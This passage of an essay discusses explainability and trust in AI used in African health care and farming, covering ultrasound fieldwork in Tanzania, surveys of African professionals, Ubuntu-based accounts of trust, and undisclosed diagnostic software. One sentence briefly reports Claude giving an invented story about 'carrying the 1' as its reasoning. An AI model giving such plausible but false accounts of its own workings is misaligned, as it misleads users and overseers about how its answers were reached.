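Effoduh found something close to this at a women's health organisation in Tanzania. The organisation used a mobile AI system to interpret ultrasound scans for pregnant women who might otherwise have had to pay for a specialist centre or travel far to reach one. The system sometimes indicated a possible problem without an explanation, or changed its assessment from one scan to the next, and some women became worried or stopped believing it. The staff, mainly midwives and public health specialists, asked the developers for training. After the training, some staff explained the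 measurements to the women in Swahili, pointed out possible errors and said when someone might need a follow-up.

According to Effoduh, this helped the women understand and trust the system. The observation comes from fieldwork without a comparison group, and the midwives also answered questions about pregnancy unrelated to the software. The women may have trusted the midwives and extended that trust to the device, as we would expect from Kroeger and colleagues' social explanations.

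A local explainer may also persuade people instead of informing them. Effoduh lists advocacy among the griots' skills, and a good advocate can make a bad system sound reliable. An honest explainer can mislead people too. A midwife who does not know why the software changed its estimate of a baby's size may offer a likely reason, such as the way the baby was lying, much as Claude offered the story about carrying the 1. Local explainers do not necessarily know how the software works. Local operators who helped Kenyan dairy farmers use a diagnostic app could not explain its results.

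The Tanzanian explainers partly met this objection, because they had learned about the system's data and performance and told women about its limits as well as its results. Effoduh also expects explainers to act as a check on biased output. To do that, they must be free to tell a woman to ignore the scan, which would be difficult for someone employed by the developer. The tests in real settings that Okolo recommends would also help. A researcher could ask the women afterwards when the system is likely to be wrong. Their answers would be better evidence of what they had learned than whether they felt reassured, because a good sales pitch can also reassure people.

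### What African professionals mean by trust

There is still little evidence about whether explanations increase trust in African countries. In *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI*, Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange (2025) studied what trust means by surveying 157 people who had grown up in 25 African countries and had a professional or educational interest in AI. Most had links to one of two workshops on trust and AI, in Namibia and Ghana, and 90% had a university degree. They answered 36 questions in English, most on five-point scales, and described in their own words what trust meant to them.

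Participants trusted AI less when it was likely to use personal data, for example in finance, employment or crime. Their views on medical AI varied with where they lived. Of the 111 living in Africa, 76 (68%) said they would trust AI used by a local doctor or a national hospital. Only 16 of the 46 who worked outside Africa (35%) said the same. Amugongo and colleagues suggest that people abroad may know more about racial discrimination in medicine, and that for people in Africa a "local doctor" may be someone they have a long relationship with. If so, participants' trust depended on their experience of medicine and doctors rather than on an explanation of the software.

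When participants described trust in their own words, they regularly mentioned consistency, transparency and accountability, but seldom explainability. Many wrote about honesty and good intentions, and one said that people mistrust those who "seem deaf to our concerns". This is weak evidence against explanations because the question was about trust in general, and few people anywhere would mention explainability when describing why they trust a friend. The survey also had no comparison group, so it cannot show that these views are distinctively African, and Baier also holds that trust depends on good will.

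The survey more strongly supports the objection that Africa is not one culture. Participants overwhelmingly agreed that people must always consider their families, neighbours and colleagues, but they were divided on whether everyone has the right to live as they want without considering how their community might judge them. Small majorities in Namibia (55%) and South Africa (53%) agreed, while 83% of Zambians, 60% of Ethiopians and 52% of Nigerians disagreed. Some of these groups were tiny, and the Zambian figure could be five people out of six. But the participants were largely educated people from similar professional circles, and a broader sample would probably have been more divided. Carman and Rosman also acknowledge that the continent has many cultures and say "Africa" for ease of reference.

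In a smaller study, *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) asked directly about explainability. They interviewed 14 experts in 10 countries, including five experts from Kenya, Zambia, Ghana and Nigeria, and asked them to define common AI values in light of their own culture. The experts wanted explanations in local languages that drew on everyday experience, and saw transparency as a basis for trust and accountability more than as technical disclosure. One described farmers who asked how an AI tool knew whether it was going to rain, and who became uncomfortable about sharing their data when nobody could tell them. Another said that people don't care how a system works as long as it is convenient.

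Oguine and colleagues attribute both of those remarks to experts from Bangladesh, not Africa. Some of the labels may be wrong, because they also attribute a comment about how "we talk" in Māori culture to the first of these experts. The study is better evidence that people in many places find technical explanations unhelpful than that Africans want a particular kind of explanation.

### Trust as a moral relationship

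Several philosophers base an account of trust in AI on Ubuntu, an African tradition of thought often summed up as "a person is a person through other persons." In Cornelius Ewuoso's version, as the 2025 survey describes it, trust goes both ways. One person believes the other will act with good will and try to do what is expected, and the other is willing to do so. Both are vulnerable, because the relationship sets moral standards for how each treats the other. The person who trusts does not have to be certain of the other's ability, whereas Jones counts competence as part of trustworthiness.

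If good intentions matter most, a clinic might gain more trust by treating its patients well over many years than by explaining its software. But a well-meaning nurse with a faulty scanner will still give wrong results, so somebody in the relationship has to know whether the scanner works. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) reports Ewuoso's own view that explainability is necessary but not sufficient for trust in medical AI. *Epistemic (in)justice, social identity and the Black Box problem in patient care* adds that nobody can tell whether an opaque system has taken a patient's social relations into account, which could matter a good deal to someone who makes medical decisions with her family.

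Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell see trust as a relationship that developers and communities have to maintain, and they object to treating it as a property that a company can build into a system and have an auditor certify. They propose four principles for maintaining trust: communitarianism, respect for others, integrity and design publicity. Design publicity means that developers explain from the start why they designed a system as they did and which values it reflects, instead of adding a post-hoc explanation. They also follow the bioethicist Behrens in replacing "respect for autonomy" with "respect for persons", which recognises both communal ties and individual choices.

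They illustrate the principles with software that advises doctors on prescribing antibiotics. Patients, doctors, pharmacists and developers would agree on its purpose, such as reducing unnecessary prescriptions without delaying treatment. The community would help decide which data to use, and patients could control how their own data is reused. Doctors and patients would test explanations on realistic cases, and the developers would record why they chose a particular format. If an update made the advice less accurate, the hospital could return to the previous version.

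Nobody has tried the whole proposal, and it would take a lot of time from people who may have little to spare. It is also inconsistent about explanations. Amugongo and colleagues criticise SHAP because it can mislead people about the basis of a decision, but they suggest that companies unwilling to reveal their code could share feature attributions, which are what SHAP produces.

### Is Ubuntu more than a slogan?

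Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) complains that writers on AI ethics often list some problems, present Ubuntu as the alternative to individualism, praise its values and stop there. A good test is whether Ubuntu would lead anyone to act differently. Much of the antibiotic example fails that test, because the European Union's experts had already asked for explanations suited to the people receiving them, and developers anywhere can hold workshops.

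The community's role in decisions about data is a more substantial change. Afrika Techno Policy accepts that relational ideas make a real difference to consent and privacy, because data about one person can affect others. For example, antibiotic-resistant bacteria spread, so records from a few patients can change what the software recommends for the whole district, and those patients' consent alone cannot settle whether that use is acceptable. Afrika Techno Policy also describes a feminist criticism of Ubuntu by Mensah and van Wynsberghe, who argue that patriarchal interpretations can keep women at the margins. This debate over how to interpret Ubuntu suggests that people do not use the word only as a slogan.

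Other writers have tried to be more specific, or to look beyond Ubuntu. Barrett (2025) analysed 50 documents from philosophy, information ethics, AI ethics and research on human-computer interaction to find African values and theories that could guide data science. *Whose responsibility?*, a review of African work on responsible AI, mentions Ujamaa, which concerns cooperative economics, and Umunna, which concerns family and social systems. The case for adopting explicability is stronger because it does not depend on any one of these traditions. A research group in Nairobi, for example, can tell herders which breeds its software was trained on without first choosing among them.

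### Patients who may not know there is anything to ask

People can ask how an AI system works only if they know they are dealing with one. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) discusses diagnostic systems whose results people can act on before a clinician reviews them. In Tanzania, software checks chest X-rays for tuberculosis, and health services can use it where there is no radiologist. In an early Tanzanian study, the software reached an AUC of 0.84. The paper also discusses screening for eye disease and tuberculosis in Zambia, and chatbots in Ghana that ask about symptoms and advise people whether to seek care.

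They say that patients in these programmes do not learn that software has assessed them, how often it is wrong, or how to get a second opinion from a person. Their evidence is limited, because they collected no data and did not ask any patients. For Zambia, they rely largely on the fact that published studies do not mention patients being told these things, but a paper on accuracy would not normally record what a nurse said to a patient. Their stronger point is that the three countries' AI strategies do not require anyone to tell patients.

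Brown and Yamoah propose three minimum requirements. Patients should learn from health workers or from the system itself, in plain words and in their own language, that a computer has analysed their data. Patients and clinicians should be able to have a person review the result before anyone acts on it. Both should also get an explanation that suits them. For patients, that means an explanation of what the system found and why.

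Human review will be the hardest of these to provide, since clinics use the tuberculosis software because they have no radiologist. Brown and Yamoah leave its feasibility in such places to future research. Telling patients about errors is much easier and could prevent serious harm. People the software flags get further tests, which can expose a false alarm, but those it clears may go home with an undetected infection and pass it on to their families. A health worker who cannot explain how the software reads an X-ray can still tell them that a computer checked it, that it misses some cases, and that they should come back if the cough does not go away.
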